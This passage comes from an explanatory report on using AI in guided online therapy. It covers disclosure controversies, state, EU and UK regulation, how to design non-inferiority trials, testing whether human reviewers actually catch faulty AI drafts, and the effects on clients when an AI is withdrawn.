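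Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly tested AI on distressed people and told them afterwards. Researchers and ethicists objected that people seeking help had not given informed consent, and asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the experiment. Others pointed out that people in distress cannot easily evaluate a notice about a new technology.

Morris replied that the first post had been badly worded. According to Morris, nobody had chatted with GPT-3 without knowing it, peers could choose whether to use it, and recipients saw a line naming Koko's bot as a co-writer. Morris also argued that the experiment was exempt from informed consent because it used no identifying information and added no risk.

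The reply answers the accusation of secrecy better than the question of consent. A peer who chooses to use AI is not consenting for the recipient, who sees the notice only when the message arrives. The reply also makes the result hard to interpret. If recipients saw the line about the bot, the high ratings came from people who had been told about the AI, which doesn't fit the claim that knowing spoiled the messages. The posts gave no figures for how ratings changed once people knew. Koko therefore adds little to the evidence on labels, but it shows how easily a service can lose public trust when it explains its AI only after the experiment.

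### Therapists who don't say

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported several cases of therapists using ChatGPT without telling their clients. One client, a man in Los Angeles, found out when his therapist accidentally shared their screen during a video session. The therapist was typing the client's words into ChatGPT and choosing from its answers. Another client, who had gone to therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, wrote to her therapist after her dog died. The consoling reply still contained a note from the AI offering a more heartfelt version.

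These individual stories don't show how common the practice is. It's Complicated (2025), a therapy platform based in Berlin, surveyed 80 therapists in private practice and found that 51.2% had experimented with AI, mainly for notes, research and educational material. Few clients would mind a therapist asking ChatGPT to explain a technique. The Los Angeles case is more serious because the client's words went to an outside company without his permission, and he thought he was hearing his therapist's judgement.

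A service can reduce the temptation to use unapproved AI by giving its supporters an approved tool and a clear rule. If it bans AI but still expects a reply every 15 minutes, some supporters will probably use AI through their own accounts, and the service won't know what to tell clients.

### Clients who don't say

Many clients don't disclose their use of AI either. In November 2026 It's Complicated published *The Third in the Room*, an anonymous survey of 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists across Europe. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) discusses the findings; Balick also contributed a comment to the report. The article's headline and summary state that about 60% of clients who use AI for their mental health have not told their therapist. One sentence in the text reverses the figure, stating that 60% have told them, which would still leave about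 40% who haven't.

Of the clients who used AI, 47% found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder. Almost all respondents (96%) used general chatbots such as ChatGPT instead of programs designed for mental health. But 69% of clients worried that AI reinforces their thinking instead of challenging it.

Among the therapists, 72% had heard at least one client mention using AI for mental health, up from 65% the year before. That rise could easily be chance, because the earlier survey had only 80 therapists. People chose whether to take part, so those with strong views about AI may be over-represented. The platform also earns its revenue from human therapists.

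American surveys have found similar results. In an American Psychological Association survey described by Scientific American, 77% of more than 1,200 psychologists said their patients use AI, and about 35% had patients who used it as an extra therapist. Most of this use goes unnoticed in therapy sessions, according to an article from the association summarised by Sentio, an American organisation that trains therapists.

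In guided iCBT, a client's hidden use of AI can mislead a supporter in ways it would not mislead someone meeting the client in person. If ChatGPT filled in the thought record, the exercise may look excellent even though the client has learned little. The client may also be getting advice that contradicts the programme, such as to avoid a party that the supporter has encouraged them to attend.

The supporter could ask about chatbot use at the assessment, alongside questions about medication and other help. Clients will find it easier to answer honestly if the supporter asks, "Some people also talk things over with ChatGPT. Do you?" than if the supporter warns them against it. A client who says yes might agree to mention any advice that surprised them.

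### What the law requires

Under the law, what the human in the loop does matters more than whether there is one. Illinois has one of the most detailed statutes, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they keep full responsibility for any AI they use. AI may handle scheduling, billing and records. If it works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must receive written notice of the AI's purpose and must consent to its use. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

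The act also bars a professional from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment recommendations if the professional reviews and approves them. For the three arrangements, this has some odd results:

- A chatbot like Therabot could not offer therapy in Illinois however closely staff watched it.
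- AI drafts are uncertain. The professional approves the words, but the act defines the support that AI may give as work that doesn't involve therapeutic communication.
- Software that warns a supporter about despair in a journal might break the ban on detecting emotions, although it never contacts the client.

The act exempts peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it probably wouldn't cover a service like Koko. Providers of guided iCBT with unlicensed supporters would have to be careful about what they called it.

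Other states have different rules. Nevada's 2025 law stops professionals from using AI to treat clients directly but allows administrative uses. Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the client asks. California requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and include instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A clinic there could therefore legally send reviewed AI drafts for months without telling patients. By October 2026, The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Therapists?* (2026) described a wave of state laws that bar AI from providing therapy. A service that works across the United States needs to check each state's rules, and will often find it simplest to follow the strictest.

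Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the European Union have had to disclose that they are AI. Data protection law also covers what clients write, and medical-device law covers software that claims to treat them. *It's Complicated* therefore somewhat overstates the lack of regulation when it says that self-help mental health chatbots have no other real obligation and meet the same standard as a chatbot that tracks parcels. The disclosure rule applies to systems that deal directly with people. It probably doesn't cover messages that AI drafts and a human supporter approves and sends, because the supporter is the one dealing with the client.

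Medical-device regulators look mainly at what the maker intends the software to do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software intended to treat depression as a device, even if staff read its conversations. Some software that only advises health professionals is exempt, if they can review the basis for each recommendation. A forecast from a neural network, such as SilverCloud's, might not qualify for this exemption, because a supporter can see the scores but not how the network weighed them. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that use.

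Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disorder, and on how much the software itself does. A mood diary that only stores entries is unlikely to count, while a program that analyses them to guide treatment probably will. The manufacturer of a device must register it and report serious incidents. Adding AI drafts to an existing programme can change what the product does, so the manufacturer should reassess the product before supporters start using the drafts.

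These device rules don't settle who is to blame when a supporter approves a harmful draft. The supporter and the service still owe the client reasonable care, and the manufacturer may share liability if the software was defective. A court would probably consider whether the supporter had the client's homework, enough time to read it and the authority to reject the draft. A service that allows one minute per message would find it hard to put all the blame on the supporter.

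## Testing whether a service has kept its human connection

A service can label its messages honestly, obey the law and still gradually lose the human contact its clients valued. Symptom scores may not reveal this loss, even if the service removes its supporters. In the Swedish six-arm trial, clients who got no feedback improved about as much as clients who did, though many never gave a final score.

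The relationship can also fail to predict symptoms in services that keep their supporters. Gómez Penedo, Babl and colleagues (2020), in *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*, followed 223 adults with moderate depression who used Deprexis, an online programme based on CBT, with weekly emails from a supporter. After treatment, clients rated their bond with the supporter and their agreement with the programme's tasks and goals, each on a five-point scale. Each extra point of agreement was associated with a PHQ-9 score 1.74 points lower nine months later. The bond did not significantly predict later symptoms. Clients who already felt better when they gave these ratings may have rated the programme more highly. Still, the bond could weaken in a service like this without depression scores getting worse.

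Some managers would reply that the bond then doesn't matter, which is reasonable if clients also stay as long and come to no more harm. But a supporter who knows a client is more likely to notice danger, and many clients value being known for its own sake. Before it sees any results, the service should decide which losses it would accept.

### Choosing the comparison

The right comparison depends on the decision the service has to make. If it already has supporters and wants to give them AI drafts, it should compare the service with and without the drafts. If it wants to know whether the supporter still adds anything, it should compare the AI with and without a supporter. Comparing the new service with usual care, such as a waiting list or ordinary GP visits, shows whether the new service as a whole works but not what the AI has changed. A service that can run only one comparison should normally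 test itself with and without the AI, because adding the AI is the change it is about to make.

Everything else should stay the same. If supporters with AI also take on more clients, the trial tests the AI and the larger caseload together. The service may plan to introduce both, but then it should describe the trial as a test of both.

The assessor also has to decide whether to randomise clients or supporters. If clients are randomised, each supporter uses AI with some clients and not others, so differences in skill between supporters largely cancel out. But supporters may pick up phrases from the AI and use them with all their clients, which makes the groups more alike. Randomising supporters, so that each works either with or without AI, avoids this but requires more clients.

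The assessor should check that supporters in the service without AI have adequate time, training and supervision. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that poor delivery can hide real differences between treatments. If these supporters have five minutes per client and mostly send templates, AI could match them without offering clients much of a relationship.

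### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with the helper | Client questionnaire in week three and at the end, with the bond questions scored separately | Clients who like the programme may rate everything highly |
| Human contact | Minutes spent talking, reading and writing, and blind ratings of a sample of messages | An open window does not mean that anybody is reading |
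| Contact with family and friends | Number of conversations in the past week and a loneliness scale, before treatment and for months afterwards | Holidays, house moves and poor memory |
| Dropout | Modules completed, last login and a short call to people who left | Some people leave because they feel better |
| Harms | Worsening symptoms, a questionnaire on negative effects and a log of serious events | People who come to harm may stop answering |
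| Helpers' workload and morale | Workload and exhaustion questionnaires, sick leave and resignations | The unhappiest helpers may leave before the survey |

Several studies of text-based therapy measure the alliance in the second or third week, according to *Responsible Relations*, a review of this research. An early rating is useful because the client's improvement has had less time to influence it.

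The usual questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, needs adapting for guided iCBT because the programme, not the supporter, sets most of the tasks and goals. Gómez Penedo and colleagues therefore used a version that measures the bond with the supporter and agreement with the programme's tasks and goals. If a service reports only the total score, high ratings for the programme could hide a weakening bond with the supporter.

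Logs should record what clients read and write as well as what supporters send, because counting only supporters' messages would exaggerate the contact. In the Deprexis study, clients received an average of 12 messages, read fewer than 10 and sent 2, and almost half never wrote. The assessor should also have raters judge whether each message in a sample responds to something the client wrote, without telling them which messages involved AI.

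Software can score higher than a person even on a good measure of bond, as a study of exercise partners shows. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) studied 280 students from the University of Lausanne, who were given a target of 10,000 steps a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to exercise alone, with another student, or with an AI partner called Alex, which appeared as either a human figure or a cyborg. For three months, partners could chat and see each other's progress. Students knew that Alex was an AI. It messaged anyone who had been silent for a day, and a language model made up its step counts to give each student a suitable challenge.

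Students rated their bond with Alex at about 4 to 4.5 out of 7 and their bond with a human partner at 2.5 to 2.7. Yet students with a human partner rated their sense that somebody was there about one point higher. This second difference is less certain because the p-value is 0.059 in the paper's text but 0.018 in a table. The human partners were fellow participants with no training and no duty to reply, and some pairs never exchanged a message. One student felt stupid for trying hard and getting curt replies. Trained supporters would probably do better because replying is their job.

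One of the bond questions is whether the partner appreciates you. An AI that sends friendly messages every day can score well on questions like this without making anyone feel less alone. An assessor should therefore ask about both the bond and social presence, the sense of being with somebody.

A high bond score didn't mean that students walked more, either. Students with human partners took more steps than those with the cyborg, but no group with a partner differed significantly from students who exercised alone. More than half of the original 280 students did not provide complete step data, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

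### Measures that studies seldom report

Many studies hardly mention harms, which are among the most important outcomes. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of 37 studies in young people, found that only 12 described how they looked for adverse events and only 8 reported them as an outcome. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* describes a similar review of 23 registered trials, of which 26% reported the number of adverse events and 17% examined whether the intervention had caused them.

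Even with better reporting, trials are too small to compare rare harms, as the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out. If none of 174 clients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7% (a rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clients). In a service with 10,000 clients, that would be about 170 people. A trial with no serious events therefore doesn't remove the need to monitor for them after launch.

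Researchers also know little about whether AI changes how much contact clients have with other people, which is the main outcome for relationship-centred design. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes displacement of human contact as documented in some groups but not yet measured across whole populations. Evidence on loneliness is also thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 people and estimated that loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations. But the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

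A service could ask its clients "On how many days last week did you talk to a friend or relative about something that mattered to you?" and "Is there somebody you could call tonight if you needed to?" It should also ask clients who don't use the AI, because people who recover from depression often start seeing friends again, which could hide a harmful effect of the AI.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

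An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A small trial can fail to rule out zero even when one treatment is much worse. Suppose each group has 30 clients and those with AI end up 0.20 standard deviations worse off. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 better to 0.71 worse. That range includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the AI might still be doing considerable damage.

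A non-inferiority trial instead compares the worst end of the confidence interval with the margin, and the new service passes if that end is within the margin. If the interval includes both zero and the margin, the trial is inconclusive. Axelsson notes that researchers quite often present inconclusive results as if they supported the new treatment.

One early trial compared guided iCBT with group CBT. The groups had 32 and 33 clients after treatment, and the non-inferiority margin was two points on a depression scale, about 0.22 standard deviations. According to *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, the researchers concluded that iCBT was non-inferior because both groups had improved significantly. But two groups can both improve significantly while one improves much less than the other. Even if the treatments were equally good, a trial of that size would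 have had only about one chance in seven of showing non-inferiority by the usual standard.

### How many clients a trial needs

If the two services really are equally good, the number of clients needed in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

The margin is in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided alpha of 0.025, so a service whose true loss is as large as the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so a service that is truly just as good has an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of 0.30, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.09, or about 174 clients per group.

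With 88 clients per group, the power falls to roughly 50%, so an equally good service would be about as likely to fail the test as to pass it. The trial would also have used a lot of clients' and supporters' time. Axelsson notes that many researchers recommend 90% power for these trials, which requires more clients.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Clients per group, 80% power | Clients per group, 90% power |
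|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 234 |
| 0.24 | 273 | 365 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 525 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,101 |

These are minimum numbers. If 30% of clients never give a final score, the 174 clients needed per group rise to about 249. Randomising supporters instead of clients also raises the number, because clients of the same supporter tend to have somewhat similar results. If each supporter has 20 clients and differences between supporters account for 2% of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs 38% more clients, or 240 per group before allowing for missing scores. With both adjustments, the trial needs about 343 clients per group, and therefore 17 or 18 supporters per group.

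### Choosing a margin that protects the human part

The advantage of human over automated guidance is only about 0.11 for symptoms, so a service could lose that entire benefit and still pass a test with a margin of 0.30. Such a margin may be suitable for showing that the course as a whole still works, but not for showing that the supporter's contribution remains.

Axelsson describes a common rule for avoiding this mistake. Researchers set the margin at no more than half the lowest plausible benefit of the established treatment over a minimal alternative. Applying the rule to the supporter's contribution would give a margin well below 0.10. Even a margin of 0.10 requires more than 1,500 clients per group, so only a large platform could run such a trial.

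Published trials use different margins, and the choice could change their conclusions. *Increasing the accessibility to internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* describes 0.24 as a common choice and acknowledges that a different margin might have changed its result. *A German climbing study on depression*, the plan for a trial of climbing as therapy, uses an established margin of 1.9 points on the PHQ-9. Given the spread of scores in the Deprexis study, that would be 0.44 standard deviations, which is far too wide for testing whether a service still needs its supporters.

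A smaller service would do better to focus on outcomes that supporters affect more, such as how much of the programme clients complete. It could also set a margin for the bond. In the Deprexis study, a margin of 0.30 standard deviations would have been about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Before the trial, the service should ask clients whether they would consider that a small loss.

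If the service must pass on both symptoms and the bond, each test needs more than 80% power. If the two results were independent, a service that was equally good on both would pass both tests only 64% of the time. With 90% power for each, it would pass both about 81% of the time.

### Checking that people really review the AI

A trial can show that a service with reviewers works, but not that the reviewers read anything. The platform's records give some indication.

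Edit and rejection rates are the easiest measures to collect. A rate of zero, as in the Swedish trial, could mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers checked them lightly. A high rate could mean that reviewers are fixing bad drafts or only making style changes, such as "Hi" to "Hello". The service should count edits that change the advice or facts separately from edits to style, and watch for changes over time. If a supporter edits 30% of drafts in the first month and 2% in the sixth, somebody should find out whether the drafts have improved or the supporter is checking them less carefully.

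The time a reviewer spends on each message can show that a check was inadequate, but it can't confirm that a check was good. A 200-word draft and 600 words of homework take more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a reviewer who approves the draft much faster than that has skipped something. A reviewer who takes ten minutes may have read carefully, or may have left the window open during a phone call.

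The most direct test is to plant faulty drafts among the real ones and block any that reviewers approve. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, so asking reviewers whether they trust the system cannot replace testing them.

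Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those with access to a chatbot that had deliberate errors in its advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose chatbot gave correct advice. Explaining the AI's advice may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

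Some studies have found much lower rates of harm. In a trial reported by *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. Pathologists adopted its error in 12 of them, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. A therapy service should report what share of faulty drafts its reviewers miss. If it reports misses as a share of all drafts, the good drafts will make weak reviewing look safe.

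Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. The 7% rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. A service should therefore plant some of its test errors when staff are busy.

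The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in therapy, and there should be enough of them to give a reliable estimate. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If a team catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 66% to 90%. The results are therefore better for judging the system than for ranking individuals. The service should tell supporters that it plants errors, but not when, or they will reasonably feel tricked.

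For risk alerts, the service should record the time from the client's message to the first contact with a person, not just from when a supporter opens the alert. It should also report the slowest responses. If supporters answer nine alerts in five minutes and one in 14 hours, the median is five minutes, which doesn't reflect the 14-hour wait that matters most. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations that raised no alert, because response times don't show whether the system missed a client at risk.

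### Where the saved time goes

When AI saves supporters time, a service can preserve human connection by letting them spend that time with their clients, or erode it by assigning them more clients. For example, a supporter who reviews 30 clients a week at 15 minutes each spends seven and a half hours on reviews. If AI cuts each review to 10 minutes, the supporter saves two and a half hours, which is enough for ten 15-minute calls to struggling clients or for reviewing 15 more clients. Larger caseloads may be the right choice if people are waiting months for help, but the service should then describe the change as more access, not more human contact.

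To see which has happened, the service should compare how many hours supporters spent on reading, writing, calls, checking AI and supervision before and after the change. It should also show which clients received that time, because an average of 15 minutes per client could mean 15 minutes for everyone, or 5 minutes for clients who are doing well and 40 for those in difficulty.

No published deployment of AI in digital therapy appears to have tracked in this way how clinicians used the hours saved. The ieso study counted clinicians' minutes per participant, which shows how much of their time the programme needed but not what they did with the time saved.

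The closest evidence comes from studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and it suggests that services should first check whether the drafts save any time. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a pilot with 162 clinicians who used about a fifth of the drafts. Their reading and writing time didn't change, though their scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. In another study from the review, clinicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and wrote longer replies.

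Doctors may take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Drafts can also create extra work. At one New York health system, software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that got no response, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). A manager who assumed that each draft saved five minutes, and raised caseloads accordingly, would leave supporters with less time per client than before.

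Lower exhaustion among supporters still matters, because tired supporters are more likely to leave, and their clients then have to start again with someone new. The service should therefore track how many clients keep the same supporter throughout the course.

### Checking again after launch

A service can still decline after passing its trial, through a series of small changes. Suppose it tests each new version of its AI against the last one, and each is worse by 0.10 standard deviations. Every version could pass a test that allows a loss of up to 0.30, but after three updates the service would be 0.30 worse than the original. Axelsson calls this "biocreep". The remedy is to keep comparing new versions with the original service. A large provider could randomly assign a small share of consenting clients to supporters who work without AI, and compare these clients' bond, dropout and harms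 with everyone else's a few times a year.

A smaller provider can at least record the date of every change to the model, its instructions or supporters' caseloads, then check whether the same measures shift afterwards. It should decide beforehand which results would make it act. For instance, it might pause AI drafts if reviewers miss more than a fifth of planted errors, or if the bond score stays more than a third of a point below its old level for two months.

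### When the AI is withdrawn

People may also feel distress, grief or anxiety when a mental health AI suddenly ends or gets worse. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) call these reactions *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which is also their paper's title, and compare the experience with therapy that ends badly. A therapist normally prepares a client for the last session, but a chatbot may shut down suddenly because a grant has run out. They use "zombie AI" for a chatbot that remains available but changes its manner after an update. They also cite research from outside therapy, in which users of the companion app Replika described a sense of loss after the company removed some intimate features.

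Kelly and colleagues classify withdrawals of an AI by whether the developer planned them and whether users had warning. A planned update without warning can be as abrupt for the client as a server failure. They recommend telling clients at the start that they may lose access to the AI, giving repeated notice, and gradually reducing its help while clients practise managing alone. Clients should be able to keep a summary of their progress and coping plan, and those at higher risk should get a longer transition and contact with a person. Kelly and colleagues also argue that keeping the AI available may be better than even a well-planned ending.

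The framework is untested, and nobody knows how common these reactions are. Warning clients at the start might make them less willing to engage, though Kelly and colleagues point out that fewer people drop out of therapies with a fixed end than of open-ended ones.

The exercise study provides a little indirect evidence, because the researchers switched off all the partners after three months and kept counting steps for another three. Compared with their own starting levels, students given an AI partner did worse than those who always exercised alone, both while Alex was available and afterwards. The gap roughly doubled after the switch-off for the human-looking version and hardly changed for the cyborg, so it is unclear whether losing the partner made any difference.

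A service that has to withdraw its AI could learn more by doing so in stages. If safety allows, it could switch the AI off for randomly chosen groups of clients a few weeks apart, with notice and a named supporter for each. It could then compare symptoms, loneliness and requests for help between clients who had lost the AI and clients who still had it. No ready-made questionnaire exists for this, but Kelly and colleagues suggest adapting existing ones, such as the Negative Effects Questionnaire. Clients whose AI only helped a supporter with drafts may hardly notice the change, so the service should first call those who talked to the AI every night.
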